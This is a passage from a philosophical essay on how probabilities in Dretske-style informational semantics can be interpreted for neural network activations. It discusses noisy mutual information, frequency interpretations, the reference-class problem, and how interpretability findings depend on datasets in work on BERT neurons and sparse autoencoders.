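Goldfeld and colleagues instead added a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to the output of every hidden unit during both training and use, so each layer passed noisy values to the next. An activation then no longer identifies its input with certainty. The mutual information is finite, and it depends on the weights because it measures how well one can tell apart the noisy activations of different inputs.

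Some of these noisy networks did compress during training, when the activations of inputs with the same label moved closer together until the noise made them hard to distinguish. The researchers found the same clustering in deterministic networks and showed that the earlier binned figures had measured it. The 2017 plots therefore recorded a real change in the network, even though the mutual information stayed the same.

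### Conditioning on an exact activation

Mutual information is an average, but Dretske's and Scarantino's definitions use the probability of a condition given one particular activation t. If activations vary continuously, any exact value usually has probability 0. The preimage formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined.

We can try to fix this by allowing a small margin around t and letting it shrink, but the answer can depend on how we measure the margin. Suppose x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3. A unit's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 3. The picture contains a cow exactly when x is less than 1. If the output is exactly 0.5, x is either 0.5, with a cow, or 2, without one.

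If the margin is on the output, so that the output lies between 0.49 and 0.51, the input is either between 0.49 and 0.51 or between 1.98 and 2.02. The second interval is twice as long because the output changes half as fast there, so the probability of a cow is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04) = 1/3. If the margin is instead on the input, so that x lies within 0.01 of either 0.5 or 2, the two intervals are equally long and the probability of a cow is 1/2. Neither probability changes as the margin shrinks, so the two procedures give different probabilities even though both narrow to the same two inputs. Mathematicians call this the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

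The standard treatment defines the probability of a cow given activation t as a function g(t). The average of g over any range of activations, multiplied by the probability of that range, must equal the probability that the activation lies in the range and there is a cow. In this example g(t) is 1/3, because the definition groups inputs by their activations. Changing g at the single point 0.5 would not affect any average, so its value there is definite only if we also require g to be continuous. The extra choice is therefore a rule for which nearby cases to count together with the exact one.

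A digital network has finitely many inputs, so these probabilities are not zero. But if every prompt has its own activation, conditioning on the exact activation only identifies the prompt. Anyone who wants to learn from similar cases still has to decide which activations count as similar.

### Does the scale belong to the network?

Saxe and colleagues object that the bins and noise used for measurement are not part of the networks and are therefore somewhat arbitrary. They also point out that if noise is added to each layer only for measurement, a later layer can appear to have more information about the input than the earlier layer from which the network computes it. This is impossible for the real activations. It is also impossible in the networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, because there the noise passes from layer to layer.

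Saxe and colleagues also show that the measured information can change when the network's behaviour does not. Take a hidden unit that computes wx, where x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the standard formula gives

I = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²).

With w = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 3.33 bits. Dividing w by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the formula then gives only 0.5 bits.

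One reply is that a computer stores numbers to limited precision, so it already bins them. In the tanh example with w = 20, double-precision arithmetic rounds both tanh(20) and tanh(60) to exactly 1, so the machine merges the inputs 1 and 3. The arithmetic the network runs on sets the size of these bins, but they are extremely fine. Single precision corresponds to roughly 2³² bins per unit, compared with 30 in the 2017 experiment, and Saxe and colleagues saw compression at machine precision only in the smallest, highest layers near the very end of training.

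A better reply is to choose the noise level based on how sensitive the next layer is. If a difference between two activations is too small to affect anything the network does later, it seems reasonable to ignore it. This deals with the rescaling problem. After the rescaling, the next layer multiplies everything by 10, including any noise, so noise of 0.01 disturbs the output as much as noise of 0.1 did before. With w = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the formula again gives 3.33 bits.

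Measuring a network's sensitivity to noise still leaves a range of possible noise levels. Goldfeld and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with different amounts of noise and counted their errors on a validation set. The network made 50 errors on average without noise, 50 with noise of 0.05, 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5. Noise of 0.5 is clearly too coarse for these networks, but 0.05 and 0.1 barely change the number of errors. For a unit with w = 1, the formula gives 4.32 bits with noise of 0.05 and 3.33 bits with 0.1. Choosing between them requires deciding how large a change in the network's behaviour matters, or what a later layer or an outside observer can use.

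A classifier that always reports the label with the highest score sorts its final activations into a few groups. This rule is part of the system, so, as Amjad and Geiger note, nobody has to pick a bin width, and the reported label can have at most log₂ k bits of information about the input when there are k labels. Hidden layers usually have no such rule. Amjad and Geiger suggest attaching one to a hidden layer, but the information in the layer then depends on which rule the researcher attaches.

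## Reading the probabilities as frequencies

One answer is that the probabilities are finite frequencies. The finite frequency of a condition is the share of cases in which it holds, within a finite set of actual cases. Its frequency given a signal is the share of cases with that signal in which the condition holds.

Suppose the training set in the cow-and-grass example contains 1,000 photographs, in the proportions of the training mix. The grass unit is on for 500 of them, and 450 of those show a cow, so the finite frequency of a cow given that the unit is on is 0.9.

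A limiting frequency is defined for an endless sequence of cases, which is nearly always hypothetical. If the condition holds in m of the first n cases, its limiting frequency is the number that m/n approaches as n grows, if the ratio converges. For the grass unit, we would imagine an endless sequence of photographs and ask what share of those that turn the unit on show a cow.

Frequencies suit a deterministic network because a unit that involves no randomness is still on for some share of the photographs. Unlike propensities, frequencies can also be conditioned in either direction. From the same 1,000 photographs, we can count how many of those that turn the unit on show a cow, or how many of those that show a cow turn it on.

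### Dretske on frequencies

Dretske's remarks support different interpretations of the probabilities. He wrote that the coincidence between the telephone calls does not affect the conditional probability, so he cannot have meant a finite frequency.

Suppose that all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, though no law requires it. Dretske held that a brain state could still carry the information that an object is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. But if every object that produces the state is a sphere, then every one is also plastic, and counting gives both conditions a probability of 1. On the frequency reading, the state would therefore carry both pieces of information.

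Dretske was more accommodating in a later essay, *Epistemology and Information*, where he wrote that an information-based theory of knowledge is compatible with several interpretations of probability, including limiting frequency. He still thought there were strong reasons to prefer an objective interpretation, but called the choice optional.

These positions are consistent if the frequencies are limiting frequencies. If the two callers went on telephoning for ever, their calls would presumably not keep coinciding, and the coincidence would disappear from the long-run frequencies.

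But a limiting frequency of 1 still allows exceptions. A fuel gauge could wrongly show fuel on its 10th, 100th and 1,000th readings, and so on through the powers of ten, but be right on all the others. It would make six mistakes in its first million readings, and its share of correct readings would approach 1, although the mistakes would never stop. By Dretske's definition, the 1,000th reading would then carry the information that there is fuel in an empty tank, but according to the same essay, information has to be true. A frequency theorist who wants to keep the strict rule must therefore add that there are no exceptions.

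### Activations that occur only once

Finite frequencies become trivial when we apply them to complete activations. If every photograph in the set produces a different activation, each activation comes from only one photograph. The frequency of any condition given an activation is then 1 if the condition holds for that photograph and 0 if it doesn't.

By Dretske's definition, the activation now carries every fact about its photograph except those true of every photograph in the set. If someone called Ruth took the picture on a Tuesday, the activation carries that information. An untrained network with random weights would do the same, as long as it gave different photographs different activations. Scarantino's weaker rule doesn't exclude these facts, because moving a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1 changes it.

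As noted earlier, an activation can identify its prompt and still leave open whether someone who types that her daughter is six is telling the truth. Reading the probabilities as finite frequencies can remove that uncertainty too. If the prompt occurs once in a corpus and its sender does have a six-year-old daughter, the claim is true in every occurrence of the prompt, so its frequency is 1, although we have learned nothing about how honest people are.

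Some activations recur. Many language models compute the activation at each token from that token and the ones before it, so two documents that open with the same five words produce the same activations for those words. Frequencies can therefore be useful for common openings. As the opening gets longer, fewer documents share it, until the class contains only one.

The usual remedy is to count by a coarser readout, such as whether the grass unit is on. How coarse it has to be depends on the size of the data set. Suppose we add a second quantity that has nothing to do with cows, and it sorts the 500 photographs that turn the unit on into equal groups at random. We can calculate how likely it is that a group contains only photographs with cows:

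| Photographs in each group | Chance that all of them show a cow |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 1 | 90% |

If each group were a pair, about four groups in five would have a frequency of exactly 1. By Dretske's rule, most values of the combined readout would then carry the information that there is a cow, but only because the groups are so small.

Someone therefore has to decide how finely to divide the cases. Höltgen and Williamson point out in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that the same difficulty arises when statisticians describe people. A person's risk of lung cancer depends on whether we count everyone of the same age, only those who also smoke, or only those who also eat the same food. If we include enough attributes, the class contains only that person.

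Höltgen and Williamson do not regard this freedom as a defect, because it lets a modeller choose a description that suits the task. That is a good reply for someone who wants predictions, but it helps Dretske less, because he thought that information was in the world before there were minds to use it. He would need something other than a modeller's purpose to pick out the right readout, such as the differences that the network's later layers respond to.

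### One photograph and many

Even with a sensible readout, a frequency of 0.9 is a property of a collection of photographs. Any particular photograph either shows a cow or doesn't. Yet Dretske's theory assigns content to individual signals.

Hans Reichenbach, a leading frequency theorist, replied that a single case has no probability of its own, and that we assign it the frequency of a class it belongs to. He recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics, which would rule out classes of one or two photographs. Wesley Salmon instead recommended the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one that no further relevant property would divide into parts with different frequencies.

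Salmon's rule does not fit a deterministic network well. We assumed that a picture always determines whether there is a cow in it, so further details can always divide a mixed class into pictures with cows and pictures without. If we apply the rule strictly, we get probabilities of 0 and 1 again. We can keep the figure of 0.9 only if we ignore differences between pictures, perhaps because we cannot use them.

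Recent theories of information make a similar transfer. In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Stegmann quotes Piccinini and Scarantino as saying that a particular event carries information about another when events of its type reliably correlate with events of the other's type. This causes no problem under the strict rule, because if every picture that turns the unit on shows grass, this one does too. Under a weaker rule, a photograph of an empty pasture that turns the unit on is assigned the same 0.9 probability of a cow as every other picture that does so. Stegmann calls such cases "wild" signals and asks whether they still carry the information that the usual condition holds.

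### The information that there is probably a cow

As Stegmann explains it, Scarantino and Piccinini deal with wild signals by putting the probability into the content. The unit then carries the information that there is *probably* a cow, which can be true even when the pasture is empty. This would also explain how imperfect signals can carry information without carrying anything false.

The proposal is hard to fit into Dretske's definition. Let Q be the statement that the probability of a cow is 0.9. A signal carries the information that Q only if the probability of Q is 1 given the signal and below 1 without it. Q is itself about a probability, so these are second-order probabilities. If they are to be objective, they must describe how often, or how strongly, the world makes a first-order probability take one value rather than another.

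Finite frequencies are not a useful way to describe the probability of a claim about the whole set. Suppose Q is the claim that 90% of the photographs that turn the unit on show a cow. Because Q is about the whole set, it cannot be true for some photographs and false for others. If we count anyway, Q is true for all 500 photographs that turn the unit on and for all 1,000 in the set. Its probability is 1 with or without the signal, so the second line of the definition fails.

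We could get other values by taking many collections of photographs and counting in how many the share is 90%. But then the cases are collections, and one picture that turns the unit on is very weak evidence of which collection it came from. Propensities are no easier to apply, since we would need a physical set-up that tends to produce tendencies of various strengths.

One conclusion in the philosophical literature is that individual signals do not carry probabilistic information. Only a sequence of signals can, where each is a sign in Dretske's ordinary sense, and the sequence carries information only about the approximate probability. In our example, the sequence would have to include signs of cows, such as correct labels, as well as readings from the grass unit, because the readings alone show only how common grass is. A thousand labelled photographs could then carry the information that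 about 90% of those that turn the unit on show a cow.

A theorist who uses only Scarantino's rule can avoid second-order probabilities, because the rule compares two ordinary probabilities. But that comparison shows only that the unit carries information about cows. A theory of content must also explain how a state can be right or wrong, which requires specifying what the state indicates about cows.

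### What an endless sequence adds

If an activation occurs only once, any frequency conditional on it is 0 or 1. Limiting frequencies avoid this problem if we suppose that each input keeps recurring. In an endless sequence of prompts, people would repeatedly write that their daughter is six, not always truthfully. The probability that the sender has a six-year-old daughter, given the activation, could then be 0.97.

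It is hard to say what fixes that number. Any finite run of data is compatible with any limiting frequency, because the first cases, however many there are, don't affect the limit. For example, a set in which 450 out of 500 pictures show a cow could be the start of a sequence in which the share of cows settles at one half.

The limit can also depend on the order of the cases. Suppose infinitely many pictures turn the unit on, infinitely many with cows and infinitely many without. If the sequence keeps repeating nine pictures with cows and then one without, the limiting frequency of cows is 0.9. If the two kinds alternate, it is 0.5. Both sequences eventually include every picture. Coin tosses happen in a definite order in time, but a set of photographs has no inherent order, and training software commonly shuffles it.

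Machine-learning researchers usually deal with both problems by assuming that each data point is an independent sample from a true probability distribution over inputs and labels, called the data-generating distribution. The law of large numbers then implies that the observed frequencies will, with probability 1, approach the probabilities in that distribution. Sequences with some other limit are possible, but their total probability is zero.

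The law of large numbers is a different claim from a frequency interpretation, although the two are easy to confuse. The phrase "with probability 1" already relies on the distribution, so the limit cannot define the distribution. The law explains what to expect of the data once there is a true probability, but not why 0.9 is the true probability of a cow given that the unit is on.

### Whether data-generating distributions exist

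Höltgen and Williamson argue that there is no true distribution, at least when the data are about people. They consider the suggestion that the true distribution might be the frequencies in a whole population from which the data set is a sample, such as everyone in the United States over 10 or 20 years. The distribution would then again be a finite frequency, but over a much larger set of cases.

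But the answer then depends on which years we include. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict income in the four largest American states, one on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. With well-tuned models, the two predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10% for about one person in ten. The models had nearly equal accuracy overall, so accuracy gave no reason to regard either period as the source of the true probabilities.

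Höltgen and Williamson also describe three people, among millions of borrowers, who share a very high income and an otherwise excellent credit profile. Two of the three happen to default. If the population's frequencies are the true probabilities, the probability of default for such people is 2/3, but it would be foolish to refuse the next applicant like them a loan on that basis. Unique activations raise the same problem, with one case instead of three. They conclude that learning should aim at patterns that predict well on average rather than match every ratio in the population, since some of those ratios arise by chance.

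One might still think that machine learning would be inexplicable without a distribution behind the data. Höltgen and Williamson answer this with a theorem that mentions only finite sets. Take l + k labelled data points, where each label is 0 or 1, and draw l of them as a training set. Consider a class of models whose flexibility, measured by the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way, is h. Call a draw bad if at least one model's error rate on the training set differs by more than ε from its error rate on the other k points. Then, provided that l is no larger than k and greater than 2/ε,

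share of bad draws < 9 × (2l)ʰ / h! × exp(−ε²l / 4).

For example, let h be 10 and ε be 0.1. With 40,000 training points, the bound is about 1, which is useless because a share can't exceed 1. With 50,000 points, fewer than one draw in seven billion is bad. Large neural networks are usually far too flexible for this kind of bound to be informative, but the same is true of the classical version with a distribution.

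The theorem counts possible draws, but it does not establish that the training set somebody actually collected is a good draw. To treat the share of bad draws as the probability of having made one, we must assume that every draw was equally likely, which Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge is an extra assumption. This assumption reintroduces some probability, but it concerns how people selected the data rather than how the world generated them.

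The same theorem also suggests the best defence of the data-generating distribution. As the number of remaining points k grows without limit, the finite result becomes Vladimir Vapnik's classical result, which assumes a true distribution. We can therefore treat the distribution as an idealisation of a very large and stable population, much as engineers treat water as continuous although it consists of molecules. The idealisation also lets us discount accidents such as two defaults out of three, which we cannot do with a bare count.

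Höltgen and Williamson accept the idealisation for stable devices such as roulette wheels and for programs that generate pseudo-random numbers. They also say that many languages may be stable enough to make it harmless, though dialects can cause problems. This exception would cover the probability that one word follows another, but not obviously the probability that a user who mentions a six-year-old daughter really has one, which depends on who is using the system and why. The share of photographed cows that stand on grass likewise depends on farming and photographers' habits.

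An engineer can accept all of this, because a model can predict well whether or not there is a true distribution behind its data. But informational semantics uses P(cow | on) to explain what the unit is about, so the value has to be fixed before anyone interprets the unit. A count over the training set meets this requirement, but it includes every coincidence in the set. A data-generating distribution can exclude the coincidences, but unless someone has built a generator, its probabilities depend on a judgement about which patterns in the data are stable.

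## Which population of inputs counts

We can compute P(cow | on) by counting over the training set, the pictures on a farmer's phone, or a newspaper's archive. The three values will usually differ, even though one photograph may belong to all three collections. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such collections the reference-class problem.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, state it exactly, adapting a definition by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Take an individual e, a condition F, and two classes S₁ and S₂ that both contain e, neither of which lies wholly inside the other. The problem arises when

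P(F | S₁) ≠ P(F | S₂)

and we can measure probabilities only for large classes, so that we cannot simply look up the probability for e.

Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a dachshund called Flint. Suppose that 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to be at least twelve, and that nobody has figures for dachshunds, which are both small dogs and boarhounds. We can't say whether the probability that Flint will reach twelve is 0.6 or 0.4, and the share among dachshunds could be different from both.

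For a network, the class depends on both the readout t and the population R that supplies the inputs, so the full expression is P(F | t, R). Even with the grass unit fixed as the readout, P(cow | on, R) is 0.9 when R is the training mix and 0.1 when R is the reversed mix.

### Why a different interpretation does not help

Many philosophers have treated this as a fatal objection to the frequency interpretation in particular. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of the other standard interpretations face it as well. The cow-and-grass example can illustrate the problem for each of them.

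The classical interpretation defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which something is true. If the cases are the four kinds of picture, two turn the unit on and one of those two has a cow, so the probability of a cow given that the unit is on is 1/2. If the cases are the 1,000 training photographs, it is 9/10. The logical interpretation defines a probability as the degree to which some evidence supports a hypothesis. "The unit is on and the picture comes from a golf club" supports the hypothesis of a cow to a different degree than "the unit is on" alone. A propensity theorist who defines propensities for repeatable set-ups must say which set-up produced the photograph, since "someone photographs a field" and "a farmer photographs her herd" may both describe what happened.

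Degrees of belief seem to avoid the reference class problem if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, since a person can then assign 0.9 to a cow without mentioning a class. But a person who assigns 0.1 is then equally entitled to do so. Most people who favour this interpretation want beliefs to fit the known frequencies, so they have to say which frequencies. Hájek concludes more generally that a version of an interpretation avoids the problem only if it gives us no reason to let probabilities guide what we expect or do. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023), a reply to a paper by Fuller, similarly argues that reading probabilities as degrees of belief instead of propensities is not enough to deal with individual cases. We would still have to decide which objective facts should constrain the beliefs.

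Hájek separates the question of what the probability is from the question of which probability to rely on. On the first, he argues that conditional probability is the basic notion, so the presence of a cow has a probability only given some condition. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are then correct, each for its own mix of inputs. He accepts that the second question remains. A theory of content could perhaps treat what a unit indicates as relative in the same way, but then we could not say that the unit indicates a cow without naming a population.

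### The narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, and it settles some cases. If we had figures for dachshunds, we would use those for Flint and ignore the figures for small dogs and boarhounds. But the narrowest class contains only Flint, and the frequency in it must be 0 or 1.

This looks like a technicality in Flint's case, because he is still alive and nobody knows which of the two values is right. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a solution that relies on this ignorance. As Thorn explains it, Kyburg states each frequency as the range in which we know it lies. A narrower class overrides a broader one unless the narrower class's range includes all of the broader one's. We know only that the frequency for the class containing just Flint lies between 0 and 1, a range that includes 0.6, so we still use the frequency for small dogs.

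Kyburg's solution does not work for labelled photographs. Suppose a training photograph turns the grass unit on and its label records a cow. We then know that the frequency of cows in the class containing only that photograph is exactly 1. Since 0.9 falls outside this single-value range, the one photograph overrides the other 499 that turn the unit on. The same happens for every labelled photograph, so 0.9 never applies to any of them. For a new, unlabelled photograph, the range is again 0 to 1, and we can use 0.9.

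So the probability would be 0.9 before someone labels the photograph and 0 or 1 afterwards. That is reasonable for someone placing a bet, and Thorn treats the results of such reasoning as relative to what a particular agent knows. It is much less suitable for Dretske's objective information. Without an agent's ignorance to limit it, the rule narrows the population to the single input, where the probability is 0 or 1 if the picture settles whether there is a cow.

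Thorn believes that critics of this kind of reasoning give up too early. He complains that they usually just describe the reference-class problem and declare it decisive, and that Hájek's doubts depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. In Flint's case, he thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. The same advice is less useful for the grass unit. If a picture belongs to one population in which the figure is 0.9 and another in which it is 0.1, we could conclude only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. Since half of all the pictures contain cows, we would not know whether the unit makes a cow more or less likely.

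Preferring narrower classes can also lead us to absurd ones. Thorn describes a class that contains Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, but nobody should use it to predict how long Flint will live. We can build a similar class from the 1,000 training photographs by combining one picture of a cow on grass with all 50 pictures of grass without cows. All 51 turn the unit on, and the frequency of cows among them is about 0.02. Theorists exclude such classes by requiring that a class be projectable, meaning that we can reasonably generalise from it to new cases, and Thorn proposes his own criteria for which statistics are relevant. So we need an independent standard for good classes before we can pick the narrowest.

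### Candidate populations for a language model

Language models are trained in several stages and then used by millions of people, so there are many more populations to choose from. Suppose a readout is on exactly when a text contains a writer's statement that her daughter is six, and we want the probability that the writer really has a six-year-old daughter.

The obvious candidate is the pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns to predict words. The corpus did most to shape the weights, so its regularities probably explain why the readout exists. Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea, accordingly limit the domain over which a correlation has to hold. But outsiders often cannot count anything in the corpus. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that the developers of the Llama models do not disclose their training data. Even the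 developers would have to decide whether to count repeats, because they may train the model on some sources several times and others once. Every training step also changes the weights, so the finished network never processed the corpus during training. We can run it on the corpus afterwards, but the resulting frequencies did not shape it. In our example, the corpus also includes novels and advertisements, in which the daughter is often imaginary.

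Fine-tuning data are the example conversations that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They come later in training and look more like the conversations the model will have, but there are far fewer of them, which makes the frequencies of rare readouts unreliable. Hired writers and other language models write many of the examples, so the sentence about the daughter may not describe a real person.

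In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These episodes are an attractive population because the scores connect an activation with success or failure. If a readout became useful to the model at this stage, the episodes would help explain how. But the inputs include the model's own attempts, so each update to the weights changes the population. If a program plays the user, the probability that the user has a daughter is 0. We would also need to decide whether failed attempts count as much as successful ones.

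A researcher's test set is often the only population for which anyone has calculated the probabilities, because it has labels. But the researcher chooses how common each condition is in it. Suppose a lie-detecting probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, flags 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one statement in a hundred is a lie in ordinary use, that falls to about 8%.

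That argues for deployment traffic, the inputs that people send once the model is in use. A company that wants to know whether to trust an alarm needs the frequencies in this population. Most people who tell a chatbot that their daughter is six are presumably parents, so the probability in our example may be high. But traffic varies from month to month and from product to product. If the same model ran in a homework app and in accounting software, the same activation would carry different information in each, although the arithmetic is identical. If thousands of people later pretended to be parents to get round an age limit, the frequency over all traffic would fall, and so would the probability for an honest message sent a year earlier. Before the model's release there is no traffic, so a finite frequency would be 0/0, which is undefined.

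The set of all possible token strings avoids these accidents of history. Under Dretske's strict rule, however, this largest possible support makes it hardest to show that a readout carries information about anything other than the input features that define it. The rule requires a probability of 1. A single odd string can lower a probability from 1, and adding strings can never raise a lower probability to 1.

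A rule that uses the weights does no better with this set. If every string up to some maximum length is equally likely and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, all but about one string in 128,000 have exactly the maximum length. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so the regularities of ordinary language would disappear. Our example has a more basic problem, because whether the writer has a daughter is undefined for a string that nobody wrote.

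### When the model supplies its own inputs

A chatbot takes each token of its reply back in as input, so much of the text it processes is its own. When a 20-word question gets a 500-word reply, nearly all of the text is the model's. Retraining the model therefore also changes the population of texts over which we would measure its activations. A slower version of this loop occurs when people publish text written by language models and developers train new models on it.

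Cho and colleagues use this dependence. They give a model only the marker that opens a text, let it write freely, and treat the result as a sample of the model's own distribution. The method requires no outside corpus, which helps when the training data are secret. But in a sample of about 103 million tokens from the model Pythia 2.8B, 99% of the vocabulary appeared somewhere and only 3.1% appeared as the first token. Such a sample also couldn't establish how often people tell the truth about their children.

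Each of these populations suits a different purpose. Training data are relevant when asking why a model developed a readout, and deployment traffic is relevant when asking whether users should rely on it. But if the readout's content should not depend on anyone's purpose, the choice of population needs some other basis.

### How much the choice changes an interpretation

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily a single data set can mislead. The Google researchers gave 624,712 sentences to BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences came from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the researchers recorded an activation of 768 numbers from the final layer. They then chose one of these numbers, which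 they called a neuron, and looked at the ten sentences from each source that gave it the highest values.

The sentences from Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering passages began with dates and described historical events. Those from the novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Researchers who each had only one of these sources could have confidently given the neuron quite different labels.

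To check that this was not peculiar to one neuron, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons and in 4 of the 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions in activation space produced patterns just as often as single neurons did.

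One reason is that the sources hardly overlap. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy from its activation alone. In the preimage formula, each source contributed different members to the set of inputs with high values. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences with the highest values tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron responds to.

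However, the top-ten comparison has a weakness as evidence about P(F | t, R), because the ten highest values in one source may be much lower than the ten highest in another. When the researchers compared these ranges for pairs of sources, only 38% of the pairs overlapped. In the other pairs, the signal differed as well as the population.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by using the whole range of activations. They divided the sentences from each source into five groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or rarer from one group to the next. Within a single source, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four sources, but if the sources were independent, chance would produce fewer than one such pair in ten million. So some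 neurons have a stable connection with particular words, although most connections found in one source do not hold in all four.

The same results contain something close to a natural reversed mix. In the novels and the question-answering passages, 7.4% of pairs had a steady trend in both sources. The two trends had the same direction for 5.9% of pairs. For the other 1.5%, a higher activation went with more uses of the word in one source and fewer in the other.

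### Features that depend on their training data

Since 2021, many researchers have turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn a long list of features and rebuild each of a model's activations from the few that are on. The BERT researchers kept the neuron fixed and changed the sentences, but the data set a sparse autoencoder is trained on also helps determine which features it learns. The population of inputs therefore affects both the readout and its probabilities.

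*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report from 2024, describes a clear case of this dependence in a small chatbot, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations of such models that is connected with refusing requests. An autoencoder trained on the chatbot's activations on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features. One trained on its activations on chat data did better, and its features also worked better for steering the chatbot's refusals.

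Not every difference between autoencoders comes from their data, though. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. With an autoencoder of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. They conclude that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

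Cho and colleagues measured how this instability varies with the data. They trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights and counted a feature as shared if it closely matched one in the other autoencoder. Their Pythia models were not trained on instructions, so data sets of instructions and answers were unlike their training data. The table gives the proportion of features that were shared.

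| Text for training the autoencoders | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61% | 13% |

For the larger model, the features were more stable when they came from its own output. For the smaller one, only FLAN made a noticeable difference. In a further comparison, ordinary web text from a collection called the Pile gave slightly more stable features than the model's own output in all five models. These figures are indirect evidence here, because they compare autoencoders that share a data set. A feature could recur in every autoencoder and still indicate something different in another population.

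The amount of data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well after training on relatively few of them, but its features are more reliably reproducible when it trains on many more. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that another researcher would find the same features.

A more direct test is to find a feature in one population and try it in others. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the language model Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, which pairs passages with questions. Half of the questions were not answered by their passage. They also trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the whole activation. On new SQuAD examples, the best features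 were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

Their other tests used the same condition in different forms. One gave values for n and u and asked for n × t. Another named a person and asked for their age, which the model could give reliably only if the person was famous. In the later of the two layers they studied, several features and the probe did well on the equations. On the celebrity questions, the probe did badly and a few of the features did considerably better. The features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining more features improved results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other sets.

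In the earlier layer, the researchers found good features for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but these weren't the features they had selected using SQuAD. So a failure in a new population doesn't show that the model has no suitable readout. The researchers may just have selected a different feature using the original population, such as one that responds to a mismatch between a passage and a question.

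Results from vision models are more encouraging. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers using autoencoder features did better on images from outside the training distribution than classifiers using the original activations, except with the ResNet model. So some readouts keep their connections across a range of populations. The choice of population matters less for them within that range, but we have to test several populations to find out which readouts they are.

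### Reconciling two models

Roth and Tolbert argue that this open choice of class does not make predictions about large numbers of cases arbitrary. Two people who make many predictions about the same population cannot keep disagreeing widely while both fit the data, because the cases on which they disagree form a class where at least one of them is wrong.

In their set-up, a model assigns each individual a probability that some condition F holds. The model is consistent with a class, to within a tolerance ε, if its average prediction for the class is within ε of the fraction of the class for which F holds. The problem at scale arises when two models are consistent with every class anyone has checked, but their predictions differ by more than ε for at least a fraction ε of the population.

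Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, and for 200 of them one model predicts a cow with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4. Of these 200, 150 contain cows, a share of 0.75, so the first model is off by 0.05 and the second by 0.35. If we add 0.35 to the second model's predictions for these 200 photographs, its average squared error over all 1,000 falls by 0.2 × 0.35², or about 0.025.

The general proof follows the same steps:

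- Divide the cases of serious disagreement into those where the first model's prediction is higher and those where the second's is. At least one of these groups contains a share of ε/2 or more of the population.
- In that group, the two average predictions differ by more than ε. There is only one true share, so at least one model is wrong by more than ε/2.
- Correcting that model lowers its squared error by an amount of the order of ε³. Squared error cannot fall below 0, so the process must end after a number of rounds of the order of 1/ε³.

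When the method ends, the two models' predictions differ by more than ε on at most a fraction ε of the population, and neither model has become less accurate. Roth and Tolbert give an example with starting errors of at most 0.1, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and fewer than 34,000 data points. The amount of data needed does not depend on how detailed the records are, so the method could in principle apply to photographs or long prompts.

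Ordinary training does not produce this agreement automatically. Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's suggestion that neural networks may avoid the reference-class problem because they learn from very detailed data without overfitting. They reply that equally accurate networks often make different predictions for the same people. The procedure also does not solve the problem for individuals. With a tolerance of 0.05, the models may still disagree seriously about one case in twenty, and prompts from people trying to trick a chatbot could easily be rarer than that.

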